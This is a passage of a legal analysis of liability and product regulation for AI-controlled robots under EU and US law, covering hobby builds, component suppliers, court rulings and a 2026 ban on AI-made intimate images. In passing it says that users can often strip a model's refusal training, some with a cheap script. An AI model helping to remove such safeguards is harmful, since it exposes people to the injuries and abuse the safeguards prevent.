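If the arm burns a visiting friend's hand with the soldering iron, the friend can claim from the kit seller without proving fault, provided that a defect in the kit caused the burn. The seller will blame the assistant, but that will be harder to argue if the seller's own website shows customers how to connect one. To claim from the nurse, the friend normally has to prove negligence under national law. This may not be difficult, since the nurse let a chatbot control a hot iron near a guest. But the Product Liability Directive's rules on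 disclosure and presumed defects don't apply to that claim, and whether the friend gets paid may depend on the nurse's household insurance.

### Selling one, publishing the code, lending it, filming it

A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. According to the Commission's general guide to product rules, hobbyists' occasional supplies normally don't count as commercial. So if the nurse builds a second arm and sells it to a colleague, she probably hasn't placed it on the market. She may not even be its manufacturer if she neither marketed it nor put it into service for her own use. She would then have fewer duties for the arm she sold than for the one she kept. If she opens a web shop and sells ten a month, she is a manufacturer in every sense and is liable for defects even if she wasn't at fault.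 The law doesn't specify how many sales make the activity commercial.

If a hobbyist publishes ordinary motor code, machinery law doesn't cover it because the code isn't meant for a safety function. A free upload by a hobbyist also isn't normally a commercial supply. But if her code includes a module that detects hands and stops the arm, and she begins selling a supported version to workshops, she is offering a safety component and has to take it through the procedure for such components.

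A free loan to a school isn't commercial either, but the school has its own duties as a deployer under the AI Act and as an employer. EU rules on work equipment require the machines it gives its teachers to comply with product law, and an arm without a CE mark and a declaration doesn't comply. The nurse could also become a provider if she builds an arm specially for the school, because putting into service under the AI Act includes supplying a system to a deployer for first use, with no mention of commercial activity. As long as the school doesn't use the arm for something like marking exams, her main duty would be to make sure that pupils know they are talking to an AI.

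Filming the arm can affect her legal position more than lending it. If she posts videos of it and earns money from advertising, her activity is arguably no longer purely personal. She is then a deployer under the AI Act, with few duties if the system isn't high-risk. She loses more under machinery law, because Article 18 protects only a non-professional user, and a professional user is anyone who operates a machine "in the course of his or her professional activity or work". If she had bought a finished arm and modified it substantially for the videos, she could now be its manufacturer. Neither law sets an income level at which a hobby becomes professional. Running a full-time channel almost certainly counts as professional activity, but earning €12 from one clip probably doesn't.

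### What the code's author and the model's supplier still have to do

The developer of the free motor code has almost no duties under these laws. The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules, and the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the kit seller ships the code with the arm, the seller is liable for it. Ordinary negligence law still covers extreme cases, such as a developer who knowingly publishes code that disables the motors' force limit and describes it as safe.

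The model supplier still has the duties that apply to suppliers of general-purpose models. These duties are lighter for openly licensed models, and none of them requires the supplier to find out what its customers have connected to the model. The supplier's own terms of use may be stricter. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its model to a motorised gun mount. OpenAI said that the project broke its usage policies and that it had found the violation before journalists asked about it.

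EU product law would have done little in that case. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and the AI Act has almost no rules for a private person's own project. National weapons law might have applied, but OpenAI could act immediately by closing an account. The case is less reassuring about whether suppliers can find such projects themselves, because videos of the device had circulated widely online.

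How much a supplier can see depends on how the hobbyist uses the model. If the hobbyist uses function calls to a hosted model, the supplier receives the hobbyist's instructions, any camera images and the list of functions. It could notice a soldering iron and stop responding. But it can't tell from a function called "move joint three" whether the machine is a desktop arm or a used industrial robot that could break someone's neck.

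When a hosted model only writes the code, the supplier sees the request and the program but not what happens afterwards. In the second round of Project Fetch, Claude's programs came to about 1,000 lines. Such programs can keep running after the supplier closes the user's account, so closing it would prevent improvements but would not stop the robot.

If the nurse runs the model on her own computer, the supplier knows at most that somebody downloaded it. It can't read her instructions, withdraw the model or make her install a safer version. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but a skilled user can often undo this training. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the supplier can enforce it only against people it can identify. The supplier could build in reporting, but users can remove it if the code is open, and few people would want a company watching their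 workbench through the robot's camera.

### Whether to leave hobbyists alone

There is a good case for not requiring a conformity assessment for hobby projects like this. A desktop arm is weak and usually endangers only its builder, who chose the risk. If she carelessly hurts someone else, she is liable, and if she does it deliberately, she commits a crime, whether or not she has a technical file. People also learn engineering by taking apart and changing the things they own, and this freedom has value even when the resulting robot works poorly. Without home inspections, requiring an assessment for every such project would stop only careful people.

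But machinery law doesn't grant that freedom to someone who builds from parts. It imposes a manufacturer's full duties on them, and they have the freedom in practice only because nobody enforces those duties. An explicit exemption for weak home-built machines would bring the law into line with practice and let authorities concentrate on strong ones.

The main argument against leaving hobbyists alone is what they will soon be able to build. Until recently, building a dangerous home robot required skill, and people who had the skill usually knew something about the dangers. The two rounds of Project Fetch suggest that the skill is becoming unnecessary much faster than models are becoming careful. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* suggests the same. Andon Labs tested 15 models on writing the software a small drone needs to find and follow a person through an office, and compared the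 results with programs its own staff had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's programs at least once on four of the five parts of the job, and on average on three. In a real flight, its program followed a person more closely than the staff's did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The equipment isn't much of an obstacle either. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a cheap consumer drone that follows someone around a house, flying mostly by itself on software from publicly available models. Clumsiness still limits what such machines can do, but Anthropic and Andon Labs found that models' average performance trails their best by only about six months.

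Negligence law also works less well when the builder understands little of what she has built. Her friend would have to show what she did wrong, possibly without a log, and she could truthfully say that the assistant wrote the program and that it had worked every other time. Criminal law deals with deliberate harm, usually after it has happened.

The case for leaving people alone still seems stronger for a weak arm on a desk. It is much less convincing for a humanoid or a used factory robot, because Article 18 exempts the owner's changes no matter how hard the machine can hit. EU aviation rules handle home-built drones better, since they limit how high and how close to other people a drone may fly outdoors, whoever made it. A similar limit on a robot's force, or on its use near visitors, would not affect the nurse's radios.

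The argument from small scale is also weaker than it looks, because code is easy to copy. Five thousand private individuals could each install the same free program on one robot at home, and a fault in it could make all the robot arms swing too far. A company that had sold five thousand such arms would have to recall or repair them, but here there may be no manufacturer that an authority could order to act.

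## Court decisions on integrators and component suppliers

A claim over a robot built by companies usually has several possible defendants: the arm's manufacturer, the model's supplier and the integrator that combined the two. There may be nobody to sue over a free program copied onto thousands of home-built arms. The most useful court decisions concern a brain-signal recorder, a coffee machine, a car, an assembly line and a chatbot. None concerns a general-purpose model that drives hardware, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

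They also have to distinguish regulatory status, which determines the rules a product must meet before anyone sells it, from liability, which determines who pays after it hurts someone. A company can be liable for a product even if another company had to certify it.

### Who sets the purpose: EU rulings on medical devices

EU medical device law, much like the AI Act, starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted it several times, but these rulings concern only regulatory status.

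Brain Products (C-219/11) concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. The Dutch company BioSemi sold it to researchers who study how people think. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended, and that BioSemi had to get it certified. Two German courts dismissed the claim before a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) reports the Court's holding that a product that meets the rest of the definition is still not a medical device if its manufacturer doesn't intend it for a medical purpose.

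The Advocate General, whose advice doesn't bind the Court, had suggested a limit. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports the view that a product suited by its very nature only to medical use is a medical device even if the manufacturer doesn't describe it as one. That might cover a robot with a syringe holder and a vein-finding camera that its maker sells "for research", but it wouldn't cover the general-purpose model inside, which has many non-medical uses.

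Snitem (C-329/16) applied the same approach to software that helps doctors prescribe. France wanted to certify such programs itself, which it couldn't do if they were medical devices under EU law. The definition of a medical device in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) expressly includes software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment. Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the software must meet two conditions, one about its objective and one about the resulting action. A program that warns of dangerous drug combinations or excessive doses can meet both, but use in a hospital isn't enough to make software a medical device. Minssen, Mimler and Mak note that the software doesn't have to act on the patient's body.

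The Court also accepted that one program can contain medical and non-medical modules. Only the medical modules need a CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify them, according to the law firm Andersen. Separating the modules is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same weights can be used to write a discharge letter and calculate a dose. A manufacturer could still create modules in the software around the model, for example with one set of functions for letters and another for doses.

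In the newest ruling, Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), the Court decided that blank wristbands on which hospitals could print a patient's name or a barcode weren't medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026) dates the judgment to 2 July 2026. The German manufacturer had argued that the wristbands helped to prevent medication errors. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device* explains that promotional statements aren't enough, because the product must also objectively perform a medical purpose or be capable of doing so. Osborne Clarke contrasts this with the law on medicines, where the way a seller presents a product can be enough.

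A general-purpose model is like the blank wristband in that the customer supplies the information that gives it a specific use. But a capable model can detect a medication error, which a wristband can't do whatever the hospital prints on it. Sidley expects the ruling to help with borderline software and AI tools, but the ruling probably offers little protection to a model supplier that advertises its assistant for checking prescriptions.

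These rulings also bear on the dispute over paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI. In *Brain Products*, a recorder did not become a medical device just because it could have helped a doctor diagnose epilepsy. This supports suppliers that want to distinguish a product's capabilities from its intended purpose, and they could cite it against the Commission's use of feasible and foreseeable uses as evidence of intention.

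The comparison is less helpful to a supplier that advertises its model for everything. BioSemi had a specific purpose, research, and could show that medical use was outside it. The case doesn't settle what happens when a supplier sets no limits on its product's purpose. It is also uncertain whether the Court would apply the Diagramm Halbach test to the AI Act, whose definition of intended purpose doesn't list functions that a system must objectively perform.

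BioSemi's argument that it did not intend its product for medical use would not help the supplier of a model whose mistakes can injure someone, because the AI Act's failure test does not depend on the supplier's intention.

### Who counts as the producer: a coffee machine and a car

Under the apparent-producer rule in EU liability law, a company that presents itself as the producer by putting its name or trade mark on a product is liable as if it had made the product. The rule comes from the 1985 directive, and the 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps it in Article 4(10)(b), as *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025) points out.

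In the first case, a Philips Saeco coffee machine caused a fire in Finland the day after a consumer bought it. The insurer Fennia paid the consumer €58,879.10 and sued Koninklijke Philips, the Dutch parent company, to recover the money. Philips replied that it hadn't made the machine. Its subsidiary Saeco had made it in Romania, and the CE marking included Saeco's logo and an Italian address. But the machine and its packaging also carried the Philips logo.

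In *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company doesn't have to do more than put its trade mark on a product to count as its producer. Finland's Supreme Court had asked about this after two lower courts disagreed about whether Philips was liable. The Court of Justice reasoned that such a company uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, which justifies making it liable, and that consumers shouldn't have to find out which company in a group ran the factory.

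The Finnish court had suggested that the actual producer was best placed to prevent such fires. The Court of Justice considered this irrelevant, because several companies can be liable at once and the injured person may choose which to claim against. A model supplier whose brand is on a robot therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that the integrator was better placed to fit a safety fence.

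The Court extended the rule in Ford Italia (C-157/23). A driver bought a Ford from an Italian dealer in July 2001, and an airbag failed in an accident that December. Ford's German company had made the car, and Ford Italia had only distributed it. Ford Italia hadn't put any name on the car, and said that its invoice had identified the German company as the producer.

In *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it made no difference whether the distributor itself had put the maker's trade mark on the product. The mark was also a distinctive part of the distributor's own name, so the distributor benefited from the same trust either way. The Court's press release, *Liability for defective products* (2024), confirms that such a distributor and the actual producer can be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the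 full amount from either.

For humanoid robots, Ford Italia matters most to sales companies. A European sales company that shares its name with an American or Chinese robot maker probably counts as a producer itself, so it can't avoid liability by naming the maker, as an ordinary dealer can. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The product supplier as a producer under the EU Product Liability Directive* predicts that the ruling will also matter for software and digital products.

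Liability is less clear if a humanoid robot has its maker's name on its back and a model supplier's logo, used with permission, on its chest. In Fennia, the court refused to add any condition beyond the mark itself, and the logo is meant to make the robot more attractive. On that reading, the model supplier would be liable for the whole robot, including parts it had no role in making, such as a knee joint.

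The supplier would reply that the logo identifies only a component. A customer who sees a tyre company's name on a tyre doesn't think the company made the car. That seems the better view where the label is explicit, such as "speech and planning by" followed by the supplier's name. A bare logo in the middle of the robot's chest is much riskier, because Philips lost its argument even though the coffee machine also carried another company's name. A supplier that wants to limit its liability should therefore control how robot makers use its brand.

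The rule covers any "distinguishing feature" on the product. Nobody has decided whether that includes a spoken name, as when a robot introduces itself with the name of a well-known assistant.

The coffee machine case also shows why regulatory status and liability are separate questions. Saeco's details were on the CE marking, but Philips could still be liable for the fire under the apparent-producer rule. Similarly, a model supplier whose logo is on a humanoid robot might be liable for an injury without being the company that has to sign the robot's declaration of conformity.

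### The robot cell that killed Wanda Holbrook

A US lawsuit over an ordinary industrial line is much closer to the factory robot cell, but it concerned liability under Michigan law, so its results don't carry over directly to the EU.

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. Its affiliate Flex-N-Gate bought robots from FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, and hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to build them into automated lines that made trailer hitches. Retractable walls divided the line into zones. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button at its door, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls to keep out robots from other zones.

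On 7 July 2015, a robot got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. Holbrook apparently climbed over the wall to fix it instead of going round to the next zone's door, so that zone stayed switched on and the wall on its far side stayed down. The zone's sensors could register a full fixture as empty if the part shifted by four millimetres. This seems to have happened after she moved the stuck robot, because a robot from the zone beyond brought in a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed to stop completely whenever anyone opened a door.

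Judge Hala Jarbou recounted in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2020) that the worker's husband had already settled with her employer for $125,000 in workers' compensation. In Michigan, workers' compensation normally replaces any other claim against the employer, so an injured worker who wants more has to sue someone else, such as the integrator or a component maker.

| Company | Role | Result |
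|---|---|---|
| A robot maker | None of its robots was involved | The court dismissed it in 2019 |
| FANUC | Made the robots on the line | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Ordered the line and bought the robots | The court dismissed it in September 2021 |
| Prodomax | Designed, built and installed the line | Product liability claims continued |

The first robot maker left the case early because one of its engineers inspected the site and found none of its machines near the accident, according to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019). That defence will be harder for a model supplier to use, because a hosted model may control every robot arm in a building, and the logs are the only way to tell which one it moved.

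FANUC left the case by agreement between the parties, and the judge didn't rule on whether a maker of general-purpose arms is liable for a dangerous cell. Flex-N-Gate left after both sides accepted that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under Michigan's product liability statute, despite earlier evidence that its own staff had helped to test and set up the line.

The main dispute was about software. The husband argued that whoever programmed the line's controller had been negligent in making one door stop only one zone. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, September 2021) held that he couldn't bring this as an ordinary negligence claim. The program was a component of the line, because the robots wouldn't have moved together without it. It was also part of the line's design, even though Prodomax's customer received the line before the programming was finished.

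This helped the companies because Michigan caps damages in product liability cases unless the defendant was grossly negligent. The husband had wanted to avoid the cap. In the EU, by contrast, treating software as a product helps the injured person, who no longer has to prove carelessness.

The reasoning fits a robot controlled by a model. The arm doesn't move without the model's function calls, so a Michigan court could treat the model as a component. It could also treat the integrator's standing instructions as part of the design, even if an engineer typed them on the factory floor. Courts in other states may disagree. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warns that the ruling may be an outlier, since most American courts that had considered the question hadn't treated software as a product.

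Prodomax also argued that Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law, manufacturers are liable for misuse only if it was reasonably foreseeable. Jarbou rejected the argument because Prodomax had foreseen this misuse. One of its managers had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people from crossing between zones, and at that point the wall was only 37 inches (94 centimetres) higher than the platform in front of it.

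So a safety measure can become evidence against the company that installed it. If an integrator's software refuses requests to pass someone a blade, the integrator can hardly claim later that it never expected one. Leaving out the safeguard wouldn't help, because a manufacturer is also responsible for misuse it should have foreseen. But foreseeing misuse doesn't prove that the product was defective. Jarbou accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, and compared it to a chainsaw, which nobody can make impossible to misuse without making it useless.

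It is unclear how the claim against Prodomax ended. The rulings establish that an integrator could face a claim for how it programmed other companies' robots, but not that this line was defective.

### The component-parts doctrine

American courts have a rule for companies such as FANUC called the component-parts doctrine, though the Holbrook case ended for FANUC before the judge had to apply it. Under this doctrine, the maker of a part isn't responsible for the whole product merely because the product contains that part. A company that makes electric motors, for example, can't inspect every saw, fan and robot that other companies build with its motors.

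There are two ways for the supplier to become liable, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) takes from an influential summary of American law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts. One is that the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The other is an exception for suppliers that get closely involved. It has three requirements:

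- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design.
- The integration made the product defective.
- That defect caused the harm.

Under the exception, the maker of a motor that works perfectly can still be liable, for example if the maker's engineers helped to fit the motor where it overheats a battery.

In Bearint v. Johnson Controls, a Florida case from 2006, the supplier had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn. The court didn't count this as substantial participation in integrating the seats, because companies design most components to work inside a finished product.

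The number of different products a component might go into also matters. In Brewer v. PACCAR, summarised by Indiana Courts (2019), a lorry with a forty-foot (twelve-metre) blind spot reversed into a construction foreman and killed him. PACCAR had supplied a glider kit, which made up a large part of the lorry, and another company had completed the vehicle. Unless a customer asked for them, PACCAR normally left out certain safety features that would have reduced the danger. It argued that only the company that completed the lorry had a duty to add them.

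The court refused to end the case on that ground. An important reason was that PACCAR could predict what the finished vehicle would be like, since the kit wasn't going into a product with several anticipated configurations.

On this reasoning, a general-purpose model is a much better candidate for protection than a glider kit. Its supplier expects customers to build it into thousands of products, most of which can't physically hurt anyone. But the protection should weaken as the range of products narrows. A vision-language-action model for humanoids with five-fingered hands has far fewer possible configurations, and its supplier can foresee many of the dangers. If that supplier offers a function that detects people but leaves it switched off unless a customer asks for it, its position begins to resemble PACCAR's.

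### Google and the Character.AI chatbot

The Florida court set out this doctrine in a case about a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavy use of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

The app's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model, before leaving to start the company. Google later supplied the company with computing services, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying the app.

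Google asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims against it, but in May 2025 the court allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. When ruling on such a request, a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the court didn't find that Google had supplied a component or caused the death. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the company hadn't created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

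The court reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

The same line would protect a laboratory that publishes a training method which a robot maker then uses for its own model. It would less clearly protect a supplier whose weights the robot maker has downloaded. The weights are also public, but the robot contains what the supplier made, not just something similar.

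On substantial participation, the court relied on allegations that Google had partnered with Character Technologies and given it access to computing infrastructure without which the app "wouldn't be a product". This reasoning goes too far if taken literally. If supplying something necessary were enough, the exception would cover a chatbot's electricity provider and the provider of any hosted model that a robot depends on, and the general rule would protect hardly any supplier.

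The court's discussion of a separate claim, for aiding and abetting, suggests a better test. The court stressed that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' specific needs, unlike a service that anyone can use on the same terms. Aiding and abetting also requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. A model supplier could face a similar claim if it knew that a customer's robot was injuring people and kept adapting the model for that customer.

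The court also held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned design choices, such as not checking users' ages, but not as far as they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. It wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

A robot should raise fewer of these difficulties, because a command that swings its arm into someone's face injures them by physical contact, not by conveying an idea. The integrator might still call the model a service, as the defendants did with the app.

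Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on whether Google was a component manufacturer. Other plaintiffs can still cite the 2025 order in support of their arguments, but a decision by a single trial judge doesn't bind other courts.

### When a model supplier helps to tune a robot

How much help a model supplier gives can therefore change its position considerably under US law. Suppose an American robot company is developing an arm that hands tools to mechanics.

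| What the supplier does | Closest comparison | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a method, which the robot company uses to train its own model | The public technology in Garcia | It hasn't supplied a component |
| Sells access to a model on standard terms | A motor sold for many machines | Liable if the model itself is defective |
| Designs a version of the model for the arm together with the robot company | The car seats in Bearint | Probably the same |
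| Tunes the model on the finished arm and helps to decide how it moves near people | Google's alleged role in Garcia | May also be liable for a dangerous combination |

The last two are hard to separate in practice. A seat maker can deliver a seat without deciding where the steering wheel goes, but tuning a model on a robot affects how the whole machine behaves. If the supplier's engineers adjust the model until the handovers look smooth, they are choosing speeds, distances and paths, which are part of the arm's design. A court could reasonably consider this more than the collaboration in Bearint, even if the contract calls it technical support.

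Liability also requires that the integration caused the defect, not only that the supplier took part in it. Suppose the engineers tune the arm in an empty laboratory, and it learns a fast path that crosses the place where a mechanic's head will be. The plaintiff can connect the injury to the tuning if the arm hits a mechanic there, but not if a bolt breaks and the arm falls off its stand, however long the engineers worked on the project.

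The exception has the side effect of discouraging suppliers from helping their customers. The supplier usually knows more than anyone about how its model fails, and a small robot company needs that knowledge. But the supplier reduces its risk by refusing to look at the customer's robot and sending a link to the documentation instead. Abolishing the exception wouldn't be a good answer, because a supplier could then shape a dangerous design and leave the integrator liable for it. It would be more practical for the supplier to help but to record which decisions it made, what it tested and which risks it passed on to the robot company.

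This American doctrine doesn't decide cases in the EU, where the Product Liability Directive has no separate test of substantial participation. If a component supplier blames the finished robot's design, a European court might still ask who designed the integration, since a supplier that chose the arm's path can't easily blame the robot maker for it.

### Getting the money back from another company

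The company that pays the injured person may not bear the final cost. *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* notes that, after Ford Italia, an apparent producer in the EU may be able to recover from the actual producer under national law. American companies often use contracts to settle who bears the cost, but two cases show how easily such contracts fail.

In the Holbrook case, Flex-N-Gate wanted Prodomax to pay its legal costs. Prodomax had sent a detailed quotation with its standard terms, which did not require this. Flex-N-Gate had replied with purchase orders for about $3.5 million and a link to its own standard terms, which did. More than eight years later, Judge Jarbou could not decide whose terms applied, because a jury would first have to determine whether the quotation was an offer or only an invitation to make one.

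When an integrator rents a model, it is usually clear whose terms apply, because the integrator accepted the supplier's terms when it opened an account. Those terms may put the whole risk on the integrator, as Google's do for connected hardware. A dispute like Prodomax's over whose terms apply is more likely in a negotiated tuning project, where both companies have lawyers and standard forms.

Flex-N-Gate's terms also excepted injuries resulting from its own design specifications. A similar clause in a tuning contract would cause disputes over what counts as a specification. If the robot company tells the supplier to make the arm speed up whenever the area looks empty, the robot company clearly made that decision. But if it asks only for "natural" handovers and the supplier chooses the speed, each company can plausibly blame the other.

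The other case concerned car brakes. A California jury awarded $24 million to the victims of an accident involving a Nissan, and Nissan spent another $6 million on the litigation, according to *Nissan North America, Inc. v. Continental Automotive Systems, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2024). Continental, which had supplied parts of the braking system, had settled with the victims before the trial. Nissan then tried to recover its losses from Continental under their contract, but the trial court in that dispute ruled for Continental.

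The difficulty was that the jury had found the braking system defective without having to decide whether Continental's part was defective. A law firm's alert states the lesson in its title, *Buyer must prove that a part was defective to obtain indemnity*, but adds that the case depended on Tennessee contract law.

A robot maker could easily make the same mistake. The injured person only needs to prove that the robot was defective, and has no reason to pay to find out whether the model, the gripper or the integrator's software was at fault. The robot maker may need a separate finding about the model to recover anything from the model's supplier. For that, it needs records, kept from before the accident, of which version of the model was running, what the cameras sent to it and which function calls it returned.

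## Rules that do not depend on a declared purpose

Most EU safety rules start from a use that the maker has declared, but there are exceptions. A part can be a safety component solely because its failure endangers people, and liability law takes account of uses that a maker could foresee. The newest exception, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans certain AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators had to make the ban work for general-purpose systems, because an image generator that can make such images can usually make harmless ones too.

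### How the ban on intimate images works

The Parliament and the Council added the ban to the July 2026 amendment in their deal of 7 May, according to a timeline by the Council of the EU. The ban covers child sexual abuse material, and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who hasn't consented.

In Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, the European Union sets out when a provider breaks the ban. One way is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, such as an app sold for "undressing" photos. The other way doesn't depend on the intended purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if all of these are true:

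- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

Suppose a tester gives an image generator fifty photos of clothed volunteers and asks for nude versions. If the generator produces forty of them, the outcome is clearly reproducible. It doesn't matter that the provider advertised the generator for holiday cards. If the tester gets only one such picture after a week of trying, the provider has a much better argument that the outcome isn't reproducible.

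For deployers, the ban still depends on purpose. They break it only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, not by generating it accidentally.

The safeguards in Recital 12 are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting uses and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and withstand the tricks that users will foreseeably try. A ban in the terms of use is therefore one safeguard among several, and a weak one if the generator still produces the banned material. The article uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", so a judge might expect more than a reduced likelihood.

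The recital mentions open-source releases only in connection with corrective measures, which have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A company that hosts a generator can block a user the same day, but an open-source developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recital still doesn't excuse that developer from cleaning the data and training the model to refuse before the release.

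It is unclear whether removing those refusals counts as a significant technical modification. It involves retraining the model, which sounds significant, but the label is harder to justify if a free script can do it in an evening. The ban also covers only AI systems, not model weights alone, so in some cases the only provider it clearly applies to will be the person who builds an app around the weights.

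### Rewriting the test for injuries

A version for machines might forbid anyone to supply an AI system that controls movement in either of these cases:

- Injuring people is the system's intended purpose.
- When users connect the system to the kinds of machine they will predictably connect it to, injury is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct reported cases.

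The ban on intimate images has no equivalent to the wording about connected machines, because such an image is harmful on any screen, while how dangerous a command is depends on the robot arm that carries it out.

Under a rule that doesn't depend on a declared purpose, a tester can check a bakery's bread-slicing arm for hazards without deciding what the arm is for. The tester puts a silicone hand on the board and orders 200 slices. If the blade hits the hand in eleven of them, the injury is reproducible. The maker can then fit a light beam that stops the blade when something crosses it, and the tester can repeat the 200 slices. The tester can also ask the arm to hit a dummy with a rolling pin. If it obeys, the maker can't excuse the result by saying that the manual mentioned only bread.

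The test also works for the humanoid that spilled boiling water on a guest. A tester fills a pan with cold, coloured water, moves a dummy into the robot's path and measures the splash. A robot that stops suddenly with a full pan will probably spill nearly every time. The result is the same whether the maker declared the robot's purpose as laundry or "household tasks", or declared no purpose. The tester can use hospital records of kitchen injuries, instead of the maker's brochure, to decide to test hot liquids.

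### When the harmful movement is the useful one

The bread-slicing arm makes the same stroke whether a loaf or a hand is under the blade. A filter can check a finished picture before the user sees it, but a robot's output is a series of joint positions, which don't include the location of the baker's fingers. A safeguard for the robot has to assess the scene as well as the output, and the scene can change while the arm is moving.

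The image ban has a milder version of this problem, because the same picture is lawful if the person in it consented. A provider that can't check consent can refuse to make any such picture, and most of its customers will never notice. A robot maker can't do the same, because a kitchen robot that didn't cut, pour or lift would be useless. Recital 14 justifies the ban as "closely tailored", and a ban on movements that might hurt someone couldn't be tailored nearly as closely.

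The rewritten test would probably also miss rare accidents, because no tester could reproduce them on demand. Suppose a humanoid spills boiling water once in every 10,000 times it carries a pan, and a family boils pasta twice a week. That family can expect one spill in about 96 years, but 100,000 such homes would have about 1,040 spills a year. Those spills would hurt far more people than a crude fault in a prototype.

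A legislator could replace "reproducible" with a maximum rate of injuries. But the actual rate depends on how often the robot carries boiling water, so the assessment would again depend on how the robot is used. It would at least rely on an estimate of what people do with the robot, which is better evidence than a sentence in the manual.

The supplier of a general-purpose assistant would be in an awkward position too. The nurse who connected one to a desktop arm gave it a list of functions, as its supplier invites customers to do, and didn't modify the model. The supplier might therefore be responsible for injuries caused by arms that it can't identify from the function calls. The "reasonable" safeguards expected of it would then have to be minimal, and the integrator or hobbyist would need to supply the rest.

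The rewritten test therefore looks most useful as a minimum requirement for catching serious dangers that anyone can reproduce. It would fit better among the safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation than among the AI Act's bans, where a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

### Approval for stated operating conditions

EU law already covers another machine that software moves among people who never agreed to the risk, the fully automated vehicle. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to describe the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as area, road type, weather and time of day, which engineers call the operational design domain. The manufacturer can't approve the system itself. An approval authority has it audited and tested for those conditions on a track, on the road and partly in simulation.

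The vehicle must detect when it is reaching the limits of the conditions it is approved for, and bring itself to a safe state if it can't continue. For example, a shuttle approved for dry weather must detect rain and respond to it.

The manufacturer still declares something, but it declares conditions, and a machine can measure many conditions for itself. It can't measure a purpose. This seems to be the most useful idea in the regulation for robots. A humanoid's approval might state that it works on dry, level floors, carries nothing hotter than 50°C and stays away from small children. How well it could keep to those limits varies a lot:

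| Stated condition | How the robot could check it |
|---|---|
| Nothing hotter than 50°C in its hands | A temperature sensor in each hand |
| A dry, level floor | Sensors in the feet, though only once it has stepped in the puddle |
| No small children nearby | Cameras, unless the child is behind the counter |
| No bleach or similar chemicals | Reading the label, if the bottle still has one |

Such an approval would have settled the argument about the cooking update. If the approval covered temperatures only up to 50°C, the maker would need a new one before letting the robot handle the pasta, whatever the maker had planned.

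The comparison with cars is limited because a car does much the same job in all its conditions, and roads have lanes, signs and a common set of rules. Kitchens have none of these, and a kitchen robot does hundreds of jobs. It could carry a plate or a toddler across the same dry floor, so the approval would have to list tasks as well as conditions, and a list of tasks is close to a declared purpose. The vehicle regulation also relies on something close to a declared purpose, since it covers particular services, such as carrying passengers or goods within a set area and automated parking.

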